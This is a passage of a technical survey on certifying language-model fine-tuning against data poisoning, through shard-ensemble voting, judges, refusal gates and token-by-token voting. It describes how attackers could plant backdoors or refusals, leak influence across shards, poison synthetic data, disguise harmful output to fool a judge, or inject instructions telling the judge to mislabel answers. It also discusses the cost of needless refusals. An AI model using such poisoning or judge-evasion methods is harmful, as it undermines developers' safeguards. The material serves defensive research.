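The ratio N/n also appears in a conjecture about every possible defence, including those that do not vote. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) define n as the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to get a given test input right with some fixed probability. They conjecture that, however a developer trains on N examples, an attack of expected size proportional to N/n can make the model no more likely to answer correctly than a random guess. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and delete examples.

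Informally, if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs n examples can no longer count on a clean sample.

Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. With n examples per shard there are N/n shards, and if the winner leads by a fixed share of the votes, the radius is a fixed fraction of N/n. If the conjecture holds, another way of combining models can beat voting by more than a constant factor only if it learns from fewer examples. With N = 20,000, a behaviour that takes 1,000 examples to learn could withstand on the order of 20 poisoned examples, and one that takes 20 examples could withstand on the order of 1,000. The conjecture does not give the constant, so these figures cannot replace a certificate.

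Wang and colleagues support it with three idealised problems:

- The learner already knows which inputs belong together and has only to learn the names of k groups. This takes about k clean examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats any defence.
- The learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. This takes about m examples, and poisoning about 1/m of the data is enough.
- Each of k classes forms a round Gaussian cloud. The clean data needed grow at least as fast as k/Δ, where Δ shrinks as the two nearest classes become harder to tell apart, and poisoning about Δ/k of the data is enough.

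In the Gaussian case, their result for clean data is only a lower bound, so it fully matches the conjecture only if some learner reaches that bound. They also give a more general argument. If no event differs in probability by more than δ between two data distributions, telling them apart takes at least about 1/δ examples, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing about δN examples. This is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because 1/δ is also only a lower bound.

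*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, 2022) proves a related theorem about an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the N training examples to spoil the answer to one test input. If some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of rules is. The error therefore stays small only if the attacker replaces far fewer than N/d examples. The number of clean examples needed also grows with d, so this is the same scaling.

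Poisoning can do more harm when the data are noisy. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that when no rule fits the data perfectly, poisoning can add an error of the order of √(dη), even if the learner uses randomness. When dη is 1%, √(dη) is 10%. Annotators often disagree about which requests a model should refuse, so attacks well below N/n may already noticeably harm safety behaviour.

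An attacker who wants to spoil many answers at once may need more than N/n poisoned examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture concerns one known target. Averaging it over many inputs treats each input as if it had its own poisoned examples, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned set for all of them. A backdoor meant to work on most triggered requests probably falls between the single-target and many-input cases.

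The conjecture is encouraging for fine-tuning because a strong starting model may need only a few examples to learn an answer format, a tone or a rule about what to refuse, which would make n small. Wang and colleagues tested the same idea on images by training the shard models with stronger random distortions. The new training recipe matched the old accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on the traffic signs. This allowed more shards, and the tolerated attack size doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the signs at similar accuracy. The recipe also used smaller batches and three to five times as many passes over the data, so the distortions may not explain the whole gain.

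A model that can learn from few examples may also pick up a backdoor from few poisoned ones. This would reduce the extra resistance to attacks larger than the certified radius, but not the radius itself.

### Agreement inherited from the starting model

Starting all the shard models from the same pretrained network can avoid almost all the accuracy loss from increasing S. In their defence against changed labels, Levine and Feizi first trained one network on all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained only a final layer on each shard's labels. Going from 50 shards to 1,000 reduced the accuracy of the vote from 90.9% to 89.0%, while the median radius rose from 25 to 392 changed labels. With networks trained from scratch, the same increase in shards reduced accuracy by about 26 points. The shared network requires trusting every image, because a poisoned image could affect all the shard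 models.

Levine and Feizi took this to an extreme with handwritten ones and sevens. They sorted 13,007 images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each shard a single labelled image. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and every correct answer was certified against changes to as many as 5,952 labels, or 46% of the total. The clusters already separated the digits, so the vote only had to decide which digit each cluster contained, and the labels added almost nothing else.

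Fine-tuning has the same property, which can make a large radius misleading. A developer who set the learning rate to zero would get S copies of the starting model, and so a unanimous vote and the maximum radius on every prompt. More generally, the less the data change the starting model, the more the shard models agree. A large radius may therefore mean that the shard models all learned the same thing, or that they learned very little.

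In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) saw something similar when they trained ensembles of 20 language models on preference data. When the models voted on phrases of five tokens (words or pieces of words), some later phrases had much larger radii than the opening ones. The answers tended to collapse into stock refusals, an effect that Ghitu and Wicker say is stronger when each shard has little data. But a large radius does not always come from a failure to learn. In their 500-shard tool-calling experiment, fine-tuning clearly improved accuracy.

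Agreement between the networks can also rise while accuracy falls. In the changed-label test on digits, Levine and Feizi tried one random seed for all 3,000 shards instead of a different one for each. The networks became more alike, including in their mistakes, and the median radius rose from 645 to 663 while accuracy fell from 93.9% to 91.6%.

Inherited agreement is still useful when the inherited behaviour is good. If the starting model already refuses a harmful request, a radius of 250 on that refusal means no attack up to that size could have trained it away, which is often what the developer wants to know. The radius doesn't show whether the ensemble learned its new task, so the developer should also run the starting model on the test prompts and report the radius separately for those where fine-tuning changed the answer.

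*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to combine models, each trained on one data source. One of its rules measures how far each model has moved the next token's probability from the starting model's. If all the models moved it in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest movement. Otherwise, it uses the starting model's probability. The rule comes with no certificate, but it separates the effect of training on the sources from what the models already had in common.

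### Faults that void the guarantee

The proof assumes that each shard model depends on nothing the attacker could have influenced except its own shard. Common engineering practices can violate this assumption without leaving any sign in the vote counts.

A poisoned starting model is the most serious fault, because every shard model can then vote for the attacker's answer, giving it the maximum radius. The same can happen if the developer has already trained the starting model on some of the data to be split. The developer can detect the fault by checking whether the starting model alone gives the same bad answer, but only with a prompt that contains the trigger.

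If cleaning steps run before the split, one inserted example can affect more than one shard. Removing exact copies of an example is safe, because they have the same hash and land in the same shard. Near-copies usually land in different shards, so if a filter keeps only one of each pair, an inserted example can change its own shard and remove an example from another. A filter that drops the lowest-scoring tenth of the data can also affect other shards, because each insertion can shift the cutoff. The same problem can arise when S depends on the size of the dataset. If a developer fixes the shard size at 28 and rounds the number of shards down, 20,019 examples give 714 shards and 20,020 give 715, so one insertion changes the divisor in the hash and reassigns nearly all the data.

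To look for such leaks, the developer can add one example to the raw data, rerun the preparation and compare each shard's checksum with its old value. If more than one shard has changed, there is a leak. Passing the test a few times does not prove that there are no leaks. If the developer can prove that one insertion or deletion never changes more than c shards, the certificate still holds, but with its radius divided by c and rounded down.

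Poisoning that acts through tuning is harder to detect. If the developer picks the learning rate or S by comparing trial runs on the same data, poisoned examples can influence that choice and, through it, every shard model. The checksums will not reveal this, because the shards stay the same while the settings change. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on separate, trusted data.

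Synthetic data can carry one attacker's influence into every shard. If a developer has a single model write 5,000 training examples and someone has poisoned that model, all 5,000 may be poisoned, far more than any radius here covers. Reading the examples may not reveal the poisoning. Narang and colleagues passed on a preference for pandas or eagles through number sequences, even after removing every output that mentioned the animal. The fault shows up as a habit that the shard models share but that is absent from both the starting model and the human-written data. A safer design puts everything one generator wrote into one shard.

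If training is nondeterministic, retraining a shard's model on the same data with the same settings gives different weights. Graphics processors can cause this, even with a fixed seed, by adding numbers in a different order on each run. The model for an untouched shard may then vote differently after retraining, which breaks the second step of the proof. A weaker guarantee remains if the randomness in each shard's training is independent of the other shards' data, because one can compare the clean and poisoned training sets under the same random draws. Even with this guarantee, nobody can check a certificate by repeating the training.

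The last fault is a hash that depends on something besides the example, such as its row number or the time it arrived. Python's built-in hash, by default, gives different values for the same text each time the program starts. The developer can detect the fault by shuffling the file, restarting the program and checking whether any example has changed shards. Wang and Feizi's weighted sum passes this test as long as the developer keeps the same weights. They used two independent sums, which made the chance of any two of their 1.28 million images sharing both values about 10⁻¹⁷. They could therefore also use the values to sort each shard into a fixed order before training.

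### Splitting by contributor

The attack size is measured in examples, but one contributor may supply hundreds of them. If a vendor supplies 1,000 of the 20,000 examples, assigning each example to a shard by a hash of its content will spread the vendor's examples over about three quarters of the 715 shards. A radius of 250 doesn't guarantee protection if that vendor is malicious.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem for federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. It hashes each participant's user ID instead of the examples, so all of a participant's data goes to the same shard. The radius formula stays the same but now counts malicious participants. Because participants can't change their ID after registering, one who rewrites all their data still affects only one shard and counts once. The certificate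 also covers individual examples, since m insertions or deletions can involve at most m participants.

In one test, Cao and colleagues divided the handwritten digits among 1,000 simulated participants in 500 groups. With 100 malicious participants, the vote provably classified 81% of test images correctly when the digits were spread evenly, and at best 74% when each participant's mix of digits was skewed. Adding groups made the vote tolerate more malicious participants but lowered its accuracy without an attack, as adding shards of examples does.

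Splitting by contributor keeps the radius small when there are few contributors. S cannot usefully exceed the number of contributors, so with four vendors the radius is at most 2, even if all four models agree.

Assigning examples to shards by contributor also leaves most models with less training data when some contributors supply far more than others. Suppose one vendor supplies 8,000 of the 20,000 examples and 300 people supply 40 each. With 100 shards, the vendor's data all go to one model with one vote, while each of the other 99 models learns from about 120 examples instead of 200. The developer could spread the vendor's data over ten shards, but a malicious vendor would then control ten votes. The certificate covers any group of malicious contributors whose shards total no more than the radius. With the vendor's data on ten shards, a radius of 30 would cover 30 of the small contributors,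 or the vendor and 20 of them. The developer has to fix the number of shards for each vendor in advance, because basing it on how much data arrives would create another leak.

Contributors also differ in what they teach. A majority vote between two answers loses any skill that fewer than half of the shard models learn, so a topic that only one contributor covers will usually disappear. Narang and colleagues saw this with four sources, three of which taught a model to end its answers with a joke. Requiring all four models to agree produced no jokes in 128 answers, while requiring only three produced 104. But lowering the requirement also allows bad behaviour when enough sources teach it. With the three-model rule, bad medical advice appeared in 1, 13 and 36 of 80 answers as the number of models trained on such advice rose from one to three.

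Finally, a count of malicious contributors means little if one attacker can pose as many. Cao and colleagues note that a powerful computer can simulate a large number of fake smartphones, and Narang and colleagues give the same warning about data sources. A developer who buys data from vendors under contract can check who they are. If anyone can open an account, the radius is a number of accounts, and the developer has to estimate how many one attacker could register.

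## Turning free-text answers into votes

Twenty shard models may all refuse a harmful request in different words. If the vote is on the exact text, each answer gets one vote, so none leads and the certified radius is 0. If the vote is on whether each of the same models refused, refusal wins 20 to 0 and the radius is 10.

Longer answers make exact matches even rarer. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and answers of about 100 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers. Slight differences in wording are enough to split the votes.

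The developer therefore needs a rule that turns each answer into one of a few labels. The proof for image labels still holds if the rule cannot be influenced by the fine-tuning data and labels each answer independently of the others. One poisoned example then changes at most one shard model, one answer and one label. The certificate covers only the winning label, not differences between answers that share it, so its usefulness depends on how the rule groups answers.

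### A judge's verdict on each answer

A judge is a classifier or language model that reads an answer and labels it, for example as refusal or compliance. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to extend randomized smoothing, an older kind of certificate, to models that write text. The attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a model that takes both pictures and text will comply with a harmful request. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. The judge labels each answer, and the most common label wins. If a label wins on a share p of the noisy copies, no change to the picture smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can make it lose. σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the Euclidean distance across all the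 pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 95%, the limit is 0.82.

Smoothing counts labels, so Seferis and colleagues had a second model, Gemma 2, label each answer as harmful or harmless. They ran LLaVA 1.6, an open model, on a published set of harmful requests. The method certified three of the four requests they show in detail and failed on the fourth, where most of the answers were harmful.

A vote among shard models has the same structure as smoothing, but it uses models instead of noisy copies of a picture, and its guarantee is measured in poisoned examples instead of distance between pictures. The vote count is also exact, because a developer can run all S models but can only sample the noise. Neither guarantee can replace the other, because smoothing covers changes to the input and assumes the model's weights are trustworthy, while the vote covers changes to the training data.

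Both certify only a label. Seferis and colleagues point out that their smoothed system returns a label instead of the answer the original model would give. A developer who has certified the label "harmless" therefore still has no text to send to the user.

A judge can also give each answer a harm score, and the ensemble can take the median. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) derives the guarantee for models that predict numbers. With an odd number S of models, if m scores are at or below a limit, the median stays at or below it after up to m − (S + 1)/2 scores have changed. With 21 models and 18 scores at or below 0.3, seven poisoned examples cannot push the median above 0.3. Checking the median against a limit amounts to a majority vote on whether each score is above it. Both methods bound the score of a typical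 answer, which may not be the answer the user receives.

### Actions from a fixed list

The developer needs no judge when the models choose from a fixed list. Seferis and colleagues give the example of a service robot with commands such as "base-forward" and "gripper-open", where a simple program can correct typing errors before the votes are counted. Ghitu and Wicker applied the idea to poisoned training data by having 500 shard models vote on which software tool an agent should call.

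When the answer is a tool call, the certificate covers only the part of the call that goes into the label. If the models vote only on the tool's name, they may all choose "transfer money" while the attacker chooses the recipient. Voting on the whole call includes the recipient, but small differences between the arguments then split the vote.

Voting on each field separately avoids the split, and the whole call is then safe from any attack no larger than the smallest radius among its fields. But the winning values may not belong together. Suppose four of ten models propose paying Anna $100, three propose paying Ben $200 and three propose paying Carla $200. Anna wins the vote on the recipient, $200 wins the vote on the amount, and the ensemble pays Anna $200, which no model proposed. Free-text fields, such as the body of an email, still have the original problem.

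### Keywords and groups of equal meaning

A search assistant faces a similar difficulty when some of the web pages it reads are malicious. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, split up the retrieved passages, where a shard ensemble splits up the training data. The model answers the question once from each passage, so one bad passage can spoil only one answer. For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote was enough. For open questions it was not, because a vote on text counts "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. They counted keywords instead:

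1. Extract the keywords from each answer, and count each keyword once per answer so that no single answer can inflate a count.
2. Discard every keyword that appears in fewer than μ answers.
3. Give the question and the surviving keywords to the model, without any passages, and let it write the final answer.

To certify the result, they sorted the keywords into those that survive whatever the attacker does, those that never survive, and those the attacker can switch on or off. They then generated the final answer for every combination of the switchable keywords and scored the worst one. If the attacker could switch more than about 15 keywords, there were too many combinations to try, so they counted the certification as failed.

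The test used ten passages, one of them malicious. With Mistral-7B, majority voting got 81% of multiple-choice questions right without an attack, and 71% were provably right whatever the malicious passage contained. On open questions from the same source, the keyword method got 71% right without an attack, a drop of 10 points, but only 38% were provably right, a drop of 33 points.

A developer could count keywords across shard models in the same way, but would need a separate model to write the final answer. Xiang and colleagues can use the same model for both steps because they assume that only the passages may be corrupted. Here the attacker may have corrupted the fine-tuned models, so the starting model, or another model trained only on trusted data, has to write the final answer.

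More keywords are also uncertain, because b poisoned examples can add a keyword to up to b answers or remove it from up to b answers. With a fixed threshold μ, a keyword that c models use survives every attack of size b if c − b ≥ μ, and never survives if c + b < μ. With μ = 8 and b = 3, keywords used by 11 or more models always survive, and those used by 4 or fewer never do. If four keywords fall in between, the writer has to produce 16 answers for the developer to check.

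Keywords suit short factual answers better than safety advice. "Never mix bleach with ammonia" and "mix bleach with ammonia" both contain "bleach" and "ammonia", and a writer who sees only those words has to guess which sentence was meant.

Seferis and colleagues' most general method groups whole answers by meaning. A judge takes the answers in order and decides whether each one means the same as an earlier one. If it does, the earlier answer gains a vote; otherwise, the new answer starts its own group. With shard models, this breaks the condition that each label depends on only one answer. Suppose ten models' answers recommend one tablet, nine recommend two, and a poisoned model's answer, which comes first, recommends "one or two". A lenient judge may match every later answer to the first, so one poisoned example can put all 20 votes in a group represented by the attacker's text. Comparing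 each answer with reference answers written beforehand avoids this, but only works if the developer can list the possible answers.

### The answer nearest the centre

An ensemble can also return one of the answers as written, with a bound on how far an attack could have moved it. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) developed this approach in *Center Smoothing* to protect images and other complex outputs against altered inputs. Their practical version returns the output with the smallest median distance to all the outputs. For text, the distance can be measured between vectors from an embedding model, which places similar texts close together.

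Their argument can be adapted to shard models. With 20 answers, let the centre be the answer that has 11 answers, counting itself, within the smallest distance. Suppose 14 answers lie within a distance R of the current centre z. Three poisoned examples can change at most three answers, so at least 11 would still lie within R of z. Any two of these are at most 2R apart, so the new centre z′ has at least 11 answers within 2R of it. Any two groups of 11 among 20 answers share a member, so at least one answer lies within both R of z and 2R of z′. The returned answer therefore moves by at most 3R.

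The last steps use the triangle inequality. Cosine distance, a common measure for text, satisfies it only up to a factor of 2, which weakens the bound from 3R to 10R. Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to the same length satisfies it exactly, so the bound stays at 3R.

The median matters because a coordinated minority can win when answers are chosen by average distance. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) warns that choosing the answer most similar to all the others removes outliers but is vulnerable to attackers who coordinate on near-identical wrong answers. Suppose an attacker controls seven of 20 models and their answers are identical, while the 13 clean answers are 0.4 apart from one another and 0.6 from each poisoned one. The average distance to the other 19 answers is 0.47 for a clean answer and 0.41 for a poisoned one, so the average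 selects a poisoned answer. The distance needed to reach 11 answers is 0.4 for a clean answer and 0.6 for a poisoned one, so the median selects a clean answer.

Some proofs about closeness also assume that poisoned text looks different from clean text. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) filter retrieved documents by their distance from a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. They prove that only clean documents remain if fewer than half are poisoned and every poisoned document is far enough from every clean one. Nobody can check that separation without knowing which documents are poisoned, and an attacker would benefit from reducing it. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the embedding that rewording cannot remove. Their tests included attackers who knew the method, but none who could query the embedding model.

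The 3R bound needs no such assumption, but it allows any change within that distance, and safe and dangerous advice can be only a small distance apart. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of cleaning instructions in which "bleach and water" becomes "bleach and ammonia". An embedding may place the two versions close together, in which case the centre method would not prevent the change.

### The refusal gate

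Refusals are easier to certify because the developer can write the refusal text in advance. In a refusal gate, every shard model answers the prompt, and the judge labels each answer as refusal or compliance. If refusal wins, the ensemble discards all the answers and returns the fixed text. The vote alone then determines the output, so no attack within the radius could have changed the text.

If compliance wins the vote, the certificate covers only the decision to answer. Some model still has to write the answer, and that model may be poisoned.

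| Who writes the answer | What poisoning can do to the text | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| One shard model, chosen in a fixed order | One example in the right shard can change all of it | Only the decision to answer |
| A shard model drawn at random | Three poisoned models among 20 that comply write it 15% of the time | The decision, and a limit on that probability |
| One model trained on all the data | Any example can influence it | Only the decision to answer |
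| The starting model | Nothing | The exact text, without anything learned in fine-tuning |
| The starting model, given the surviving keywords | It can switch keywords whose counts are near the threshold | A finite set of texts |
| The shard model nearest the centre | It can move the text a limited distance | The decision, and that distance |

The ensemble can also build the text by voting on each token or by combining the models' probabilities, which gives other kinds of guarantee.

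Combining these methods may work better than using any one alone. The starting model can handle requests that fine-tuning should not have affected, and a fixed set of templates can cover routine answers. For all other requests, the developer has to accept a weaker guarantee or give up some of what the fine-tuning taught.

It is sensible to also run the judge on the finished text before sending it, whichever model wrote it. But this check relies on the judge recognising harm in text that an attacker may have designed to look harmless. The gate doesn't need this, because on a harmful request it only needs enough clean models to refuse and the judge to recognise their refusals.

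The gate offers little protection when the request is harmless. Every shard model should comply with such a request, so a unanimous vote to comply doesn't help detect a hidden command, such as the credential upload that Pallakonda and colleagues planted.

### Setting the threshold for refusal

A majority vote treats wrongly answering and wrongly refusing as equally bad. A developer who is more worried about harmful answers can refuse whenever at least t of the S models refuse, with t below S/2. If n ≥ t models refuse a request, an attacker has to change n − t + 1 votes to get an answer, so the radius is n − t. For example, if 17 of 20 models refuse and t = 5, the radius is 12, because 12 changed votes still leave five refusals. With the same votes, a majority vote with ties going to refusal has t = 10 and a radius of 7.

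The lower threshold makes it easier to block harmless requests. If n models refuse a request and n < t, the ensemble answers, and t − n more refusals would stop it. The radius of the decision to answer is therefore t − 1 − n. With t = 5 and no model refusing, the radius is 4, and five poisoned examples, one in each of five shards, can block the answer. If two clean models refuse by mistake, three are enough. The table gives the radius for S = 20.

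| Refusals needed (t) | Harmful request, 17 refuse | Harmless request, none refuse | Harmless request, 2 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | Refused without an attack |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 15 | 2 | 14 | 12 |

The largest possible radius is S − t for a refusal and t − 1 for an answer. These add up to S − 1, so changing t raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Raising both requires more shards.

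The attack sizes tabulated earlier are a rough guide to whether this exchange is worthwhile. With 20 shards, lowering t from 10 to 5 raises the radius against harmful answers from 7 to 12. This covers no additional attack in the table, because the smallest attack that made models agree to harmful requests or answer them had size 5 and the next had size at least 50. The same change lowers the radius against planted refusals from 9 to 4, which gives up protection against the larger of the two refusal attacks, whose sizes were 2 and 9. On these counts, t = 10 looks better, although a developer may still prefer t = 5 if one harmful answer would do far more harm than many needless refusals.

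A low threshold also causes mistakes when nobody attacks. If each of 20 shard models wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, there is a 26% chance that at least two refuse a given harmless request and a 0.3% chance that at least five do. But the models share a starting model, so their mistakes aren't independent, and they will tend to refuse the same borderline requests. The developer should measure how often wrong refusals coincide on real requests before choosing t.

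*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) applies a one-sided rule at its limit, t = 1, to defend against attackers who add text to a harmful prompt. Its method, erase-and-check, removes parts of the prompt, runs a safety filter on the original and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, and each additional check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

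### Errors in the judge and attacks on it

Every vote passes through the judge, so the developer must not train it on the suspect fine-tuning set. Otherwise, one poisoned example could in principle change all 20 labels. The starting model can serve as the judge if the developer trusts it. Alternatively, each shard model can reply to the prompt with a single word, "refuse" or "answer", before it writes anything else. The vote then needs no judge, but a model's one-word reply might not match what it would have done if given the prompt alone.

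The judge should also read each answer separately. If all 20 answers are in one prompt, a poisoned model's answer can include an instruction to label every answer as compliance. The user's request can also contain such an instruction, which would affect all the votes without any poisoning. Hiding the request from the judge removes that risk, but makes a short reply such as "No" harder to label.

Even an honest judge makes mistakes, and Seferis and colleagues give a formula for them. Suppose that the judge swaps the two labels at random with probability ε. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the judge reports a share of q = ε + p(1 − 2ε), so

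p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 5% and the reported share q is 80%, the true share is 83%. They conclude that a developer who doesn't know ε can safely use q when q is above one half and ε is below one half, because the true share is then at least as large as q.

That conclusion depends on the judge making both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose it never mislabels a harmless answer but misses 40% of the harmful ones. If 80% of the answers are harmful, it labels 52% of the answers harmless. "Harmless" wins the vote, even though the judge labels 68% of the answers correctly. Such one-sided errors are more dangerous with shard models, which inherit similar phrasing from the starting model, so the judge can make the same mistake on most of their answers.

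The judge's errors affect a refusal gate's usefulness and radius, but the certificate is still correct because it covers the whole system, including the judge's mistakes. If the judge mistakes compliance for refusal, the gate may return the fixed refusal unnecessarily. If 20 models refuse and the judge mislabels three of the refusals as compliance, the count is 17 and the radius at t = 5 is 12 instead of 15.

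A system that votes on whether the answers are harmless and then returns one of them is more exposed. A poisoned shard model can write harmful instructions disguised as fiction or computer code, which the judge labels harmless. The disguise doesn't give the attacker more influence over the vote count, since the proof already assumes full control of that model's vote. But if the system returns that model's answer, one poisoned example has produced a harmful output, however wide the vote margin was.

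Other guarantees that define safety through a classifier have the same weakness. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) proves a statistical upper bound on the risk of unsafe output, defining risk as one minus the probability a guardrail model gives that the text is safe. A dangerous answer that the guardrail model rates 99% safe therefore counts as a 1% risk. Xiang and colleagues used a language model to score longer answers. They acknowledge that such a judge is imperfect and note that human ratings could replace it.

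Using several judges can reduce the dependence on any one of them. *RoPoLL* (2026) combines the scores of a panel of language models by taking their geometric median. In a simulation with 30% of the scores corrupted, the geometric median stayed close to the uncorrupted scores, while the mean moved well away from them. The shard certificate still holds with a panel if its members are fixed, have never trained on the suspect data and score one answer at a time. A panel helps less when the judges make the same mistakes, which is likely if they are versions of the same model.

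## Certifying text token by token

The refusal gate certifies the decision to answer, but a single model, possibly a poisoned one, then writes the text. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker proposed having the whole ensemble generate the text instead. Every shard model reads the prompt and votes for the next token. The ensemble appends the token with the most votes to the prompt, and the models vote again. This way, no shard model controls any word by itself, and the method doesn't need a judge to read the answer.

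Each vote is over a fixed list of options, the tokens in the vocabulary, so the proof for image labels also applies here. Each shard model's choice must depend only on its weights and the text so far. If the models sample tokens rather than always choosing the most likely one, the developer has to fix the random numbers in advance for each shard and position. Otherwise, a model could change its vote by chance even if the attacker didn't alter its shard.

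Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties. Stability means that poisoning up to a given size cannot change the output. Validity means that it cannot make the ensemble produce a specified harmful output. In their example of cleaning instructions, the safe version (bleach and water) begins with "You" and the dangerous one (bleach and ammonia) begins with "To". Replacing "You" with "To" breaks stability but is harmless by itself, so a validity certificate can allow that change and rule out only the dangerous advice.

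### Stability of an opening

The first token's radius follows from its vote lead over the runner-up. Later tokens are harder to certify because the ensemble's vote on the tenth token, for example, depends on the first nine. If poisoning changes the first token, even the clean shard models get a different input and may vote differently on the tenth. The tenth token's radius therefore holds only if the first nine tokens are unchanged.

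A proof by induction solves this. Let r_i be the certified radius of the vote at position i, calculated on the text the ensemble actually wrote, and let r be the smallest of r_1 to r_L. Take any attack of size b ≤ r.

1. The ensemble votes on the first token after reading only the prompt, which the attack does not change. Since b ≤ r_1, the first token stays the same.
2. Suppose that the first i − 1 tokens have stayed the same. The shard models then read exactly the same text before vote i as they did without the attack. At most b of them vote differently, and b ≤ r_i, so token i also stays the same.
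3. Repeating step 2 up to position L shows that the whole opening stays the same.

In this example with 20 shard models, ties go to the winner:

| Position | Winning token | Votes for it | Votes for the runner-up | Radius of this vote | Radius of the opening so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 16 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | cannot | 14 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | help | 18 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | with | 20 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
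| 5 | that | 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The vote counts alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because an attacker who controls r_i + 1 well-chosen shard models can change token i, unless an earlier token has already changed. Ghitu and Wicker's printed proof covers only this half of the argument, by showing that changing one token changes the opening. The guarantee itself needs the induction, which the printed proof omits.

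The radius of the opening can only stay the same or fall as the text grows. In this example, it drops from 4 to 1 at the fifth token, where the runner-up might be "this", which would make no difference to the user. The certificate covers the complete answer if the vote for the token that ends the text also has a large enough radius, but one close vote between two harmless words is enough to prevent this.

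### How many votes it takes to force a chosen token

A validity certificate for one token depends on how many votes an attacker must change to make a particular harmful token, the target, win. Let v be the number of shard models that already vote for the target, and n_a the number that vote for a rival token a. The attacker does best by switching votes from rivals to the target, because any other change helps the target less.

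After m changes, the target has v + m votes. To win outright, it must leave every rival with at most v + m − 1. The attacker therefore has to remove whatever each rival holds above that level, and can remove only m votes in total:

Σ max(0, n_a − (v + m − 1)) ≤ m

where the sum runs over all rivals. The smallest m that satisfies this is the number of votes the attacker needs, and the certificate covers attacks of up to m − 1 examples. (Ghitu and Wicker call m itself the radius, so their radii are one larger than a certified radius as defined here.)

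Suppose that nine of 20 shard models vote for "Sorry", nine for "I" and two for "Sure", and that "Sorry" wins the tie. A single changed vote can make "I" win, so the stability radius is 0. Making "Sure" win is much harder:

| Votes changed (m) | Votes for "Sure" | Most that a rival may keep | Votes to remove from rivals | Does "Sure" win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 14 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | No |
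| 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 | Yes |

With six changes, the attacker can take three votes from each rival, and "Sure" wins with 8 votes against 6 and 6. With five, "Sure" has 7 and the two rivals share the other 13, so one of them must have at least 7 and the attacker can at best force a tie. If ties went to "Sure", five changes would be enough, so a developer should write the tie-breaking rule so that known harmful openings lose.

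The lead of one token over another gives a weaker bound. "Sure" trails "Sorry" by seven votes, and overtaking it takes four changes, but that alone leaves "I" with nine votes. The full condition has an equivalent form that shows how the rivals act together. Let N_s be the total number of votes for the s strongest rivals. After the attack, they hold at least N_s − m votes, and can hold at most s(v + m − 1) if the target is to win. Rearranging gives a minimum for every s, and the attacker has to meet the largest:

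m = max over s of ⌈(N_s − s(v − 1)) / (s + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, s = 1 gives 4, and s = 2 gives 16/3, which rounds up to 6.

Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, follows the same attack. It moves votes to the target, first from the leading token until it ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on. It stops when the target wins.

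### An error in the printed formula

The paper's formula for the algorithm's result does not agree with this derivation. It includes the votes the target already has, so it gives roughly the vote total at which the target ties for the lead instead of the number of votes that must change. If "Sorry" has 9 votes, "I" has 9 and the target "Sure" has 2, the formula gives 7, although 6 changes are enough.

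The error grows as the target gets more votes. If 11 models vote for "Sorry" and nine for "Sure", changing two votes makes "Sure" win 11 to 9, but the printed formula gives 10 as the number of changes needed. A developer who relied on the formula would think the ensemble was safe from nine poisoned examples when two could be enough. Subtracting the target's existing votes and rounding up instead of down gives the right number in both examples.

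The mistake does no harm when no shard model votes for the target. If all 20 vote for "Sorry", an attacker needs 11 changes and the formula gives 10, which is slightly cautious. The same expression appears again in the proof, so it is probably not just a typo, though the code behind the experiments may still be correct. The main text covers only attacks smaller than the radius, but the appendix also includes attacks equal to it, which could succeed. Anyone reusing the method should compute m directly from the condition above.

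### Forcing a whole harmful phrase

To certify against a phrase, the developer appends its words to the prompt one at a time. The ensemble votes on the first word given only the prompt, on the second given the prompt and the first word, and so on. At each position i, the developer calculates m_i, the number of votes an attacker needs to force the phrase's next word. This number is 0 if the ensemble would choose that word anyway.

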